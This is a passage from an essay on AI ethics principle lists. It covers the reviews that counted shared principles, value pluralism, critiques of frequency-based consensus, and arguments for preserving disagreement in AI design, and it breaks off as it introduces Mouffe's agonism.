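# Value pluralism and common-ground consensus in AI ethics principles

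## AI ethics principles and the dispute over common ground

An AI ethics principle is a short general statement of what artificial intelligence (AI) should respect or achieve, such as privacy or fairness. Governments, companies, universities, professional societies and campaign groups publish lists of these principles, most of which date from 2016 or later. Because the lists overlap, several teams of researchers have tried to reduce them to a shared core. Others dispute whether this is possible or wise.

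Lists of AI ethics principles vary widely in length. Microsoft's had 75 words in 2019, while the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, had more than 108,000, according to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019). The entries also differ in kind. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) point out that equality is a value, responsibility a principle in the strict sense, and auditability a technical requirement, yet all three are listed as "principles". Almost none of these lists have legal force. Lawyers call them soft law, meaning guidance that an organization issues but nobody can enforce in court.

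Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 84 AI ethics documents by issuer. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions wrote 9, inter-governmental or supranational bodies 8, and non-profits and professional societies 7 each. The remainder came from industry alliances, a federation of trade unions, a political party and a few others. These bodies are commonly grouped as public, expert or private. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 of the 84 documents. No African or South American country had its own document in the sample.

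Of those documents, 88% came out after 2016. Jobin and colleagues link this increase to the growth of AI research and to public fears about job losses, malicious use, biased decisions and unaccountable systems. Governments responded by appointing expert committees, often to write guidance. The European Commission, the OECD, Singapore and the UK House of Lords all had one. Google and SAP published principles in 2018. Jobin and colleagues also see self-interest as a motive, since whoever writes the principles can shape them to fit their own priorities.

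Hagendorff argues more bluntly that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves and that specific laws are unnecessary. His example is the Partnership on AI, an association that includes Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, whose members can point to their membership whenever regulation comes up. This is plausible for companies, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Public bodies issued 26 of the 84 documents, slightly more than companies and their alliances did, and a government has no need to prevent its own laws.

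### Four reviews in search of a core

By early 2018, even specialists had lost track of the AI ethics principles being published. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled hearing of a new set "every other day" and wanting a yardstick to compare them. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) worried about a "market for principles" in which organisations shop around for the list they find most agreeable. Four reviews from 2019 and 2020 tried to organise the principles. Three counted how often each principle appeared, while the fourth, by Floridi and Cowls, started from medical ethics.

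Jobin and colleagues ran the broadest search. They searched pages of links, ran six keyword searches on Google, followed citations, and kept watching for new documents until April 23, 2019. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these into eleven principles, drawing on the philosophical literature for the headings, and counted the documents in which each appeared. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half, which the team saw as an emerging convergence, although they found that issuers understood these five in widely different ways.

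In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and four co-authors coded 36 documents by hand and identified eight themes. According to Dotan's *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021), each document had to represent an organisation's views, have fairly senior authors and be an official publication. The documents' languages included Chinese and Spanish, which Jobin and colleagues did not cover.

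Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines, leaving out most that concerned a single country and most corporate policies, except a few that had become well known. He used a stricter definition of a mention, counting an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21, and he wrote that they "seem to provide the minimal requirements" for ethically sound AI. The published version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), covers 22 guidelines; in Dotan's summary, privacy and fairness each appear in 82% of them and accountability in 77%.

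Floridi and Cowls started with the four principles that medical ethicists already use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. They then extracted 47 principles from six recent documents by reputable organisations and compared them with these four headings. All six documents included some form of the idea that people should be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, which did not fit under any of the four. Floridi and Cowls therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?". Together, the five headings cover all 47 principles.

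| Review | Documents | Method | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Counting mentions | In more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47). Less often: beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13), solidarity (6) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Counting mentions, grouped into themes | As Dotan reports them: fairness and non-discrimination in every document; privacy and accountability in 97% each; transparency and explainability in 94%; safety and security in 81%; professional responsibility in 78%; human control of technology and promotion of human values in 69% each |
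| Hagendorff | 21, later 22 | Counting explicit discussion | Minimal requirements: privacy, accountability, fairness (17 of 21 each). Next: transparency, safety, common good (15 each) |
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | Starting from bioethics | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability |

The lists match only in part, and some of the mismatch comes from choices that the reviewers had to make. A review that counts mentions needs a threshold for the share of documents that must mention a principle before it is called common ground. Jobin and colleagues highlighted principles that appeared in more than half of their documents, and beneficence fell two documents short. A threshold of three quarters would have left only transparency and justice. The breadth of each heading also affects the count. Their "justice and fairness" heading includes bias, diversity, accessibility, redress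 and the distribution of benefits, so a document can more easily count as mentioning it than as mentioning "dignity", which is not grouped with other terms.

Headings matter even more in the bioethics approach, because its five are general enough to hold nearly anything. Privacy has its own entry in five of the six lists, but Floridi and Cowls file it under non-maleficence. They file sustainability under beneficence. They also report that three later documents, including the OECD principles that 42 countries adopted, contain all five principles. But Floridi chaired the project behind one of the three and sat on the European Commission's expert group, which wrote another. Floridi and Cowls themselves describe how their framework fed into the Commission's guidelines and how those influenced the OECD. The match is therefore good evidence that the framework had influence, but not that separate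 groups arrived at the same five principles independently.

Later reviewers have surveyed as many as 200 guidelines, but most of the argument about common ground developed around these four.

### Value pluralism

The philosophical side of the dispute concerns value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Monists, by contrast, believe that one value underlies all the others. For the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, that value was pleasure, and liberty or friendship mattered only for the pleasure they brought.

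The best-known pluralist is the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In his last essay, excerpted in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (Berlin, 1998), he held that human values are many but finite ("74, or perhaps 122, or 26") and objective, because pursuing them is part of being human. A person who does not live by a value can still understand why someone else does.

According to Crowder (2018), in *Pluralism, Kant and Progress*, pluralists deny that fundamental values are multiples of some basic unit, and that any single rule, such as "liberty always comes before equality", ranks them in all cases. Someone who gives up the common unit but keeps a fixed ranking is, for Crowder, still a monist. Pluralists can still rank values in a particular situation, for reasons specific to it.

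Value pluralism is often confused with relativism, but they are different views. Relativists hold that each person or culture has its own values and that nobody can be wrong about them. Berlin rejected relativism outright, denying that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, says that pluralists think there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value. So a pluralist who defends variety among AI ethics principles can still tell a company that its list is bad.

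Value pluralism is also commonly confused with disagreement between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes the claim that there are many moral values from political pluralism, which concerns how far a government may restrict people in living by their values. Disagreement between people and conflict between values can each occur without the other. Two strict followers of Bentham, who hold that only pleasure is valuable in itself, may quarrel for years over which policy produces more of it. Conversely, an engineering team whose members agree about everything can still face a conflict of values. Jobin and colleagues give the example that larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but the need for such datasets conflicts with giving individuals control over their data to protect privacy.

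Pluralists often add that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of a student who must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Suppose law offers security and philosophy offers intellectual freedom. If the student chooses law, she may choose well and still regret the freedom she gave up, and her regret makes sense because law offers no substitute for it. On a simple monist view, she took the larger amount of the same thing, so it is hard to see what there is to regret.

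A choice between conflicting fundamental values need not be arbitrary. Monists disagree, arguing that without a common standard nobody can weigh such values against each other, which makes the choice irrational. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) shows that pluralists are divided over how to reply. Berlin in his earlier work accepted that such conflicts have no rational solution. Others rely on practical wisdom, the trained judgement with which a person can recognise the better option without being able to derive it. Ruth Chang proposes a broader value that includes both of the competing ones and determines how much each counts in the circumstances. For a student choosing between security and intellectual freedom, this might be a good working life, to which both contribute. Blum counts Chang's version among the strongest forms of pluralism. If something like it is right, people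 writing AI ethics principles can make reasoned trade-offs between privacy and fairness in a given case, though they still cannot get the answer from a fixed ranking.

Value pluralism does not rule out a shared list of principles. Berlin thought that all human beings must have some values in common. Crowder agrees that pluralists can appeal to a universal core, such as the badness of poverty, exploitation and war, but he warns that it covers only the most basic concerns. It does not include freedom of speech or freedom of religion, because most societies in history did not value them. A pluralist should therefore expect some common ground on AI, but only on basic concerns.

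### What "common ground" can mean

Much of the quarrel persists because authors use the phrase "common ground" for three different things.

Common ground can mean the principles that most documents mention, which is what the counting reviews measure. Transparency, which appears in 73 of 84 documents, qualifies by any reasonable threshold. However, the number of documents does not show how many parties agree. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has three reports in both the Jobin and the Hagendorff samples, and the IEEE has two editions of the same work in each, so their views are counted more than once. The counts also leave out people who live with AI systems but have published nothing.

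Common ground can also mean what all the parties now accept. This standard is much harder to meet, and counting the documents that mention a principle cannot show that it has been met. Eleven documents in the Jobin sample do not mention transparency. Their issuers may oppose it, take it for granted, or never have thought about it. Even when one issuer does mention a principle, another may accept the term but reject the first issuer's interpretation of it.

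Lastly, common ground can mean what all the parties could accept after reflection, once they have heard each other's reasons and set bare self-interest aside. Rudschies and colleagues use this sense when they borrow from Crowder the idea of "terms acceptable to all concerned". Dignity appears in only 13 of the 84 documents, but few issuers would reject it if asked directly, so it might do well by this standard. The standard is hard to apply because someone has to run the discussion or guess how it would end.

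Critics argue that a core of shared principles chosen by how often they appear in documents leaves out concerns that only some groups hold, even when those concerns are ethically important. Defenders argue that people and states facing the same technology cannot act together without shared principles. The objection to counting documents does not apply to defenders who mean agreement reached after reflection, and the need for some agreement among states does not show that counting can find it.

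Many authors hold part of both views. Jobin and colleagues call harmonisation between countries desirable but do not want to sacrifice "cultural and moral pluralism" for it. Floridi and Cowls offer a single framework but concede that it would benefit from other regions' perspectives, because their six documents all came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. Rudschies and colleagues object to picking principles by frequency, but they also warn that developers and users of AI will face incompatible sets of rules if the lists stay this scattered. They too want a social consensus, which they want the actor groups to reach by arguing with one another.

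## The case that counting common ground leaves out some groups' concerns

Rudschies and colleagues compared the four reviews and found that only one principle, justice and fairness, appeared in all four cores. They attributed some of the differences to the reviews' samples and methods, but they also suspected that governments, experts and companies want different things from AI ethics. If so, any core would depend on whose documents the reviewers had read.

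On a more generous reading, accountability could also count as common to all four cores, because Jobin and colleagues included it under responsibility and Floridi and Cowls included it under explicability. That would make two shared principles instead of one, which is still few for four attempts to summarise much the same literature.

Rudschies and colleagues worried more about what the cores left out than about the mismatch. They quote Fjeld and her co-authors, who were "frequently asked" why sustainability did not feature more prominently in their review and replied that they "did not find a concentration of related concepts" large enough to make a theme. That is a good answer as a report on 36 documents. It gives no reason to think that the environment matters less than privacy, but a list of core principles that omits it can easily leave that impression. Sustainability is then an omitted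 concern, meaning one that at least one group holds but the shared list leaves out.

### Forty documents, sorted by author

To see whose concerns a count of common ground leaves out, Rudschies and colleagues collected 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019 and sorted them by actor type. Public bodies wrote 14, experts 14 and private companies 12. The team drew on four existing collections and a web search, choosing documents to get similar numbers for each type. The sample included corporate statements, government strategies, declarations and discussion papers. Very few documents came from the Global South, partly because the sample was limited to English.

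They then read each document for the principles it proposed, adding a code for each new one, and read everything twice so they could apply codes added late to documents read early. This produced 49 principles. At first they separated principles that appeared in a clear list from those mentioned only in the running text. Some documents had only one kind, which made comparison difficult, so they eventually counted any mention.

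That rule is generous. A company that mentions fairness once in passing counts the same as a government that spends a chapter on it, whereas Hagendorff usually required at least a paragraph. This makes the high scores less impressive and the low scores more striking, since a document went uncounted only if it left a principle out altogether.

Seven principles appeared in at least three quarters of the documents, and all seven match themes in the review by Fjeld and colleagues. So the study confirms much of the common ground that its authors criticise. The table converts the study's main percentages into numbers of documents. The last column, which is not in the paper, leaves out the companies.

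| Principle | Public (14) | Expert (14) | Private (12) | All 40 | Without private (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 14 | 13 | 11 | 38 (95%) | 27 (96%) |
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 | 35 (87.5%) | 25 (89%) |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 | 33 (82.5%) | 24 (86%) |
| Responsibility | 10 | 13 | 8 | 31 (77.5%) | 23 (82%) |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 (77.5%) | 25 (89%) |
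| Safety and security | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 (75%) | 22 (79%) |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 | 30 (75%) | 23 (82%) |
| Non-maleficence | 10 | 12 | 5 | 27 (67.5%) | 22 (79%) |
| Human and citizen rights | 11 | 9 | 5 | 25 (62.5%) | 20 (71%) |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 (47.5%) | 19 (68%) |
| Democracy and rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 (42.5%) | 16 (57%) |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 (40%) | 15 (54%) |
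| Accuracy and completeness | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 (40%) | 14 (50%) |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 (37.5%) | 13 (46%) |
| Dignity | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 (32.5%) | 13 (46%) |

The paper has a few slips that don't affect the argument. It gives transparency as 97.5% in one table and 95% in another. The figures for the three groups add up to 38 of the 40 documents, which is 95%. Its 92.7% for transparency among companies must be a misprint for 91.7%, or 11 of 12. It also reports that Hagendorff's three minimal requirements appear in at least 90% of the guidelines he reviewed, but Hagendorff wrote "nearly 80%".

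### Why freedom misses the cut

Freedom is the clearest case. Ten public documents and nine expert documents mention it, but no company documents do. That makes 19 of 40 documents, or 47.5%, just short of a majority. Without the company documents, it would be 19 of 28, or 68%, about the same share as non-maleficence has in the full sample.

Freedom therefore fails partly because of how many company documents the team happened to collect. With nine instead of twelve, it would have appeared in 19 of 37 documents and passed. But the gap between companies and other actors is very unlikely to be due to chance. If actor type made no difference, the probability that all 12 company documents would be among the 21 that do not mention freedom would be about one in 19,000.

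Democracy and the rule of law follow the same pattern, rising from 42.5% to 57% when the companies are excluded. Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games, is the only company that mentions them. It promises not to "knowingly develop AI tools and experiences that interfere with" normal democratic government. Contestability, people's ability to challenge what an AI system decides about them, rises from 40% to 54%.

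Dignity and sustainability miss the threshold with or without the company documents. When those are excluded, both principles appear in 46% of the remaining documents, while accuracy and autonomy appear in exactly half. Fourteen public and expert documents mention autonomy, but no company document does.

Rudschies and colleagues do not separate two causes of omission. Most public and expert documents mention freedom, but another group's silence on it pulls its overall share below the frequency threshold. Dignity is left out under a majority rule because only a minority of documents mention it, even among public and expert documents.

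The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer can correct for dilution by reporting each actor type separately, or by asking companies whether they object to freedom. Separate reporting also shows that a majority of the public documents, eight of 14, mention sustainability. It would still leave out dignity, which has no majority in any group. Including dignity would require lowering the threshold or arguing for it on its merits.

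Some concerns are so rare that lowering the threshold for common ground would not include them. Hagendorff found that only one of 21 guidelines discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use, mining for raw materials and the poorly paid people who label training data. Only the Montréal Declaration discussed democratic control of AI systems, and none of the guidelines discussed industry funding for university research.

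The paper's claim that companies most often "hinder" principles from becoming common ground is therefore right about freedom, democracy and contestability, but not about dignity or sustainability. The gap on sustainability may be due to chance, since two or fewer company mentions would occur about 7% of the time even if actor type made no difference. Expert documents, not company ones, are the least likely to mention value-alignment, the principle that AI should fit human or societal values. It appears in four of the 14 expert documents, half of the company documents and 13 of the 14 public ones.

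Removing the companies only shows how the count changes. Companies build many of the systems in question, so calling the result common ground without them would be odd.

### Intersection, majority and union

A merged list can include the items on every original list (the intersection), on more than half of them (the majority), or on any of them (the union). The table below applies these rules first to the cores of the four reviews, as Rudschies and colleagues line them up, and then to the three actor types. The second column covers only the 15 principles in the earlier table, and a principle is on a group's list if more than half of that group's documents mention it.

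| Rule | Four reviews | Three actor types |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1: justice and fairness | 6: transparency, privacy, fairness, responsibility, safety and security, accountability |
| Majority | 3: adds privacy and accountability | 10: adds explainability, non-maleficence, human and citizen rights, freedom |
| Union | 12: adds transparency, responsibility, explainability, safety and security, human control, human values, non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy | 13: adds democracy and rule of law, contestability, sustainability |

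The principles that appear in a majority of the four reviews are exactly those on Hagendorff's list of minimal requirements. Even a combined list of every principle in the reviews does not include freedom, democracy, contestability or sustainability by name, although it includes autonomy, which is close to freedom. Each review left out these principles or placed them under a broader heading, so combining the reviews cannot recover them. Finding the omitted concerns requires going back to the documents that the reviews summarize.

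Counting by actor type works better because it includes freedom, which two of the three groups mention, and companies' silence no longer lowers the total. All three rules exclude dignity. However, counting by actor type gives 12 company documents the same weight as 14 from public bodies, and splitting experts into academics and campaigners would change the results.

The intersection of the 40 individual documents is empty, because not even transparency appears in all of them. Their union contains all 49 principles, so it leaves out nothing that any issuer raised, but it is of little use to an engineer deciding what to attend to.

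### From frequency to importance

Rudschies and colleagues use value pluralism to argue that leaving out freedom is a mistake, which frequency counts alone cannot establish. They start from Crowder's argument that there are many reasonable ways to rank genuine goods. Sorting principles by frequency also produces a ranking, but it reflects only what issuers chose to write about. Sustainability fell six mentions short of a majority in Rudschies and colleagues' sample, and it is hard to believe that six more would have made it more important.

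They then argue that counting adds up the preferences of those who take part, so the principles that rank highest reflect "the most dominant viewpoints", and values that minority groups put forward can disappear.

Hagendorff makes a similar point about gender. Women made up 37.1% of the guidelines' named authors, or 31.3% without three reports from the AI Now Institute, which is led mostly by women. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that men tend to approach moral problems through rules and justice, and women through care and relationships. Hagendorff thinks this explains why privacy, accountability and fairness dominate the guidelines, while care, help and ecological networks appear in almost none. AI Now's reports come closest to an ethics of care, but AI Now is only one organisation, and the fact that it was set up to study the social effects of AI could explain the difference just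 as well.

Finally, Crowder holds that a genuine good is still valuable when people choose against it, and that they "must not be indifferent" to it. A pluralist can accept that dignity sometimes has to give way, but will want a reason. A frequency threshold removes dignity from the list without anyone having considered it. The list also makes the debate look more settled than it is, which discourages people from reopening it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper about AI assistants, attributes to Berlin, the philosopher Bernard Williams and the later John Rawls the similar idea that a genuine conflict of values should be visible to the people deliberating, "not smoothed over".

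How often a principle appears is different from how important it is, and I think nobody in this dispute would deny that once it is put plainly.

 

The point about dominance fits the data less well. Companies were the smallest group in the sample, and they kept freedom out of the common ground by not mentioning it, which is closer to a veto than to domination by a majority. Rudschies and colleagues also compare only types of institution. They have no figures on ethnic, religious or other minorities, so their claim about minority groups is a plausible extrapolation.

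Crowder's principle is about choosing between goods that conflict, but a reviewer who leaves freedom off a list of frequent principles has not chosen against freedom. How much the omission matters depends on how people use the list. It matters little for a government whose constitution protects freedom, but it could matter a good deal for a product team that uses the list as its only checklist.

Rudschies and colleagues also present their argument as a rejection of monism, including the view that a small set of values overrides all others. But people can highlight a few principles without claiming that they override other values. Jobin and colleagues, for example, highlight five principles and still say it is unclear which should have priority when they conflict.

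### Does silence mean disagreement?

A company that does not mention freedom may not oppose it, and a larger study helps to interpret such omissions. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) examined 112 documents: 54 from public bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a category that includes universities. Two researchers separately scored each document on 25 topics, marking each topic as absent, minor or substantive, and then resolved their disagreements.

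Company documents were narrower in the larger study too, covering 12 of the 25 topics on average, against 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for public bodies. But they were also much shorter, at 14 pages on average against 46 and 39, and they treated the topics they covered in roughly the same depth as the others. Brevity may therefore explain some of the omissions. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because ten of the 12 companies in the smaller study included privacy and none included freedom.

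The wording of a category probably also affects what gets counted. Schiff and colleagues list "consent and autonomy" among the topics the private sector emphasises, while Rudschies and colleagues found no company that mentioned autonomy. A company that asks for users' consent before collecting data could count under "consent and autonomy" but not under "autonomy".

The five company documents that cite human rights as a whole are a bigger difficulty. Human rights include the right to freedom and rest on human dignity. If citing human rights counts as mentioning both, then freedom and dignity each appear in at least 25 of the 40 documents, the number that cite human and citizen rights. Both would pass the majority threshold, and the paper would lose two of its main examples of omission.

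Rudschies and colleagues know about the five documents and reasonably reply that privacy is a human right too, yet most companies also list it separately, which they never do with freedom. Public and expert bodies tend to cite human rights in general and also list freedom, autonomy and dignity separately. This suggests a difference in priorities, although Rudschies and colleagues admit that they can only guess at the reason. It does not suggest that companies reject freedom, though the word "omitted" could be read that way.

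Reviewers could also answer that they were describing the documents, not judging what matters. This defence suits Jobin and colleagues well. They published the counts for the less common principles too, and called the neglect of sustainability "particularly problematic" because AI needs so much computing power and energy. Hagendorff's review has a section on omissions. Rudschies and colleagues themselves concede in a footnote that nobody chooses the principles of a universal guideline by majority vote.

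The defence is weaker for phrases such as "minimal requirements", which are claims about what an ethical system needs. It fails for Floridi and Cowls, who offer their five principles as a framework for others to adopt, although they did not choose those principles by frequency. The criticism applies best to anyone, reviewer or later reader, who treats a count as a complete list of what AI ethics should cover.

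### The problem of self-interest

Pluralists argue for respecting different lists of principles because the lists express genuine values, but Rudschies and colleagues recognise that some may not. Companies exist to make products and profits, and may avoid principles that would restrict their work. Their documents favour principles for which the law already sets rules or engineers already have technical fixes, such as privacy, non-discrimination and security. Rudschies and colleagues argue that if companies chose these principles to serve their own interests, the choice "could not be called ethical", because an ethical judgement has to rest on concern for others and on reasons that apply to everyone.

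If companies leave freedom off their lists out of commercial self-interest, their silence is a poor reason to drop it from a shared list. This strengthens the case against counting common ground. But it also weakens the appeal to value pluralism, because the differences between companies and governments would then partly reflect conflicting interests, and pluralism gives no reason to respect differences of that kind.

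The standard for what counts as ethical is also strict. Many philosophers, including utilitarians, would judge a principle more by its effects than by why someone adopted it. For example, a company can protect privacy even if it does so only because its customers demand it.

The pattern may have other explanations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations differ in what they see as their responsibility. A company may write about its products and customers, and leave unemployment or democracy to governments. They also consider a more self-interested motive, that companies may use ethics documents to signal good intentions. Rudschies and colleagues suggest that sustainability, solidarity and trust are rare across all groups because it is hard to say what these principles require of an AI system. The documents alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and Schiff and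 colleagues propose interviewing the people who wrote them.

Governments have interests too. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies emphasized economic growth and unemployment far more than companies or NGOs did, and that many openly aimed to compete with other countries. Public bodies did not pay correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights. If self-interest disqualifies a list of principles, it also disqualifies quite a few government lists.

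### Deliberation instead of counting

Rudschies and colleagues criticize counting but not consensus. They argue that the usual search for consensus tends to produce the lowest common denominator. They propose deliberation in the tradition of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free discussion.

In their proposal, the actor groups and other members of society would first clarify what they mean by their principles, since many are vague enough to hide disagreement. Each side would then try to understand the others with some imagination and sympathy, as the legal ethicist Bradley Wendel recommends for encounters between rival cultures. Finally, they would ask whether everyone could accept each principle on moral grounds. Principles that rest on pure self-interest should fail this test, because other people will have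 no reason to accept them.

Schiff and colleagues offer a little evidence that documents written with less participation cover fewer topics. They found that about half of public documents came from highly participatory processes, while about three quarters of company documents came from closed ones. They do not claim a causal link between participation and coverage, and they warn that badly designed participation can be superficial.

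The test would probably deal well with a principle that serves only its author, but it is less clear how it would handle a group's refusal to accept a principle. If companies rejected contestability because handling appeals is expensive, somebody would have to decide whether that objection was selfish or a reasonable concern about cost, and the proposal does not say who. Without such a judge, requiring everyone to accept each principle gives every group a veto, just as the intersection does. The intersection of the three actor types' current lists includes six principles, but not freedom. Deliberation would restore freedom only if companies came to see its importance, or turned out never to have objected to it.

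## The case for preserving disagreement

Rudschies and colleagues would replace counting with argument, but they still want the argument to end in agreement. Some pluralists doubt that it will or should. They hold that people will keep disagreeing about values however long and well they argue, and that groups often think better when they keep acknowledging their disagreements. Value pluralism alone does not imply either claim.

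### Rational convergence and the quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject what they call the "axiom of rational convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would all arrive at the same ethics. They think much research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) takes this axiom for granted. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had spent longer growing up together. The proposal implies that much present disagreement is a mistake that better thinking would remove.

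Leibo and colleagues call the assumption of convergence an axiom, by analogy with geometry. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's assumption about parallel lines got different but equally consistent geometries, such as spherical geometry, and Leibo and colleagues think AI ethics can likewise do without assuming convergence. The analogy shows at most that the assumption is optional. They argue that it is also doubtful, because some disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. People disagree, for example, about whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need, effort or social rank.

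A believer in convergence can correctly answer that no actual disagreement refutes the axiom, because nobody has ever observed ideal conditions. But an agreement that would arrive only under conditions nobody can create is little help to people who have to write rules for AI today.

Leibo and colleagues also reject the usual distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that standards of evidence are norms that vary between cultures. This claim is harder to accept, and they don't hold to it consistently. They later separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and their case only requires that disagreements over values persist.

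One alternative to convergence comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt". The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are the conventions, laws and institutions that let these communities live side by side. Legislators from opposing parties can pass a budget without agreeing on what matters in life, provided they follow the rules of the chamber. People may also obey a rule out of habit, because it suits them, because they accept the judge's authority or because the state forces them to.

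For AI, Leibo and colleagues draw four recommendations from this:

- AI systems should have more information about the setting they work in, including local customs and the roles of the people present.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release.
- Authority over their behaviour should lie with several overlapping bodies, from individual users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

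A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that gives technical support. A company that wants one assistant for every setting has to make it bland enough for the strictest setting.

This also challenges lists of AI ethics principles. Leibo and colleagues borrow the political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed norms of a particular culture, and "thin" morality, the abstract principles that supposedly hold everywhere. They argue that people who write thin principles always bring in assumptions from their own thick morality. If so, a principle such as fairness looks neutral mainly to people who already share its writers' idea of fairness.

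Yet Leibo and colleagues' own proposal keeps a small set of limits common to all communities. The company that supplies the underlying model would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails", and communities would customise their systems within "broader societal constraints". Leibo and colleagues do not explain how people who disagree about values would choose these guardrails or constraints. Their first recommendation also requires a good deal of personal information, as they acknowledge, so it conflicts with privacy, one of the most widely shared principles.

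### What disagreement is good for

A development team can have practical reasons to preserve disagreement even if it has no view on whether ethics converges. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) describe the risk of perspectival homogenization, which arises when part of a system's development shuts out relevant disagreement, or weakens its influence, without good reason.

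Hate speech is the main example for those who want to preserve disagreement. Companies train moderation systems on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, and usually keep only the majority's label. Suppose two labellers recognise a homophobic insult but most miss it. The training data then records the post as harmless, and the system learns to let similar posts through. This makes the system less accurate and harms the people the insult targets. Systems also make the opposite error, such as wrongly flagging posts in African American English as toxic.

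Fazelpour and Fleisher give four reasons why disagreement can improve what a group knows. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and make different mistakes, and they share information more thoroughly when they don't assume everyone thinks alike. Members of marginalised groups may have learned to recognise harms that others overlook. People who expect a challenge give reasons and check the other side's reasons, which is why groups that disagree do better at the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Finally, disagreement is evidence about reliability, so a developer who learns that labellers split over certain posts should have less trust in a system trained on those labels.

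The second reason comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. Fazelpour and Fleisher think AI developers often misapply it. People achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. Members of the group do not have one automatically, and outsiders who take part in that work can achieve one too. Hiring more labellers from a minority may therefore add little insight while making the team falsely confident that it has included everyone.

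They divide each development task, such as labelling data or writing rules for a model, into three stages.

| Stage | What developers decide | What Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Whether disagreement would help, and whose views to include | Look for relevant knowledge and standpoints, for instance through community experts and advocacy groups |
| During the task | How participants work and communicate | Let them see and answer one another's reasons instead of collecting isolated judgments |
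| After the task | What to record and report | Keep individual labels and the reasons for dissent, and tell users where people disagreed |

Preserving disagreement helps most when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that only people in a certain situation have. It may help little with routine work. Technical tasks can also benefit. For example, one tester may spot a privacy leak because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with the system's output, and a majority vote would discard her finding as an outlier.

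When an AI system presents a dispute to users, Fazelpour and Fleisher favour giving the competing views equal space if they are equally well justified. If there is a justified consensus, they favour giving each view space in proportion to its support, because equal space would exaggerate the support for outlying views.

This is a strong case for keeping disagreement during an inquiry and on the record afterwards, but a weaker case against consensus as a goal. The Wason task has a correct answer, and arguing helps a group find it. Someone who believes in rational convergence could accept nearly everything Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend, since people would converge through this kind of argument.

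### Mouffe's agonism

Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist at the University of Westminster, rejects consensus as a goal. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) is about democracy and never mentions AI, but one of its two main targets is Habermas, whose account of deliberation Rudschies and colleagues adopt. The other is John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice.

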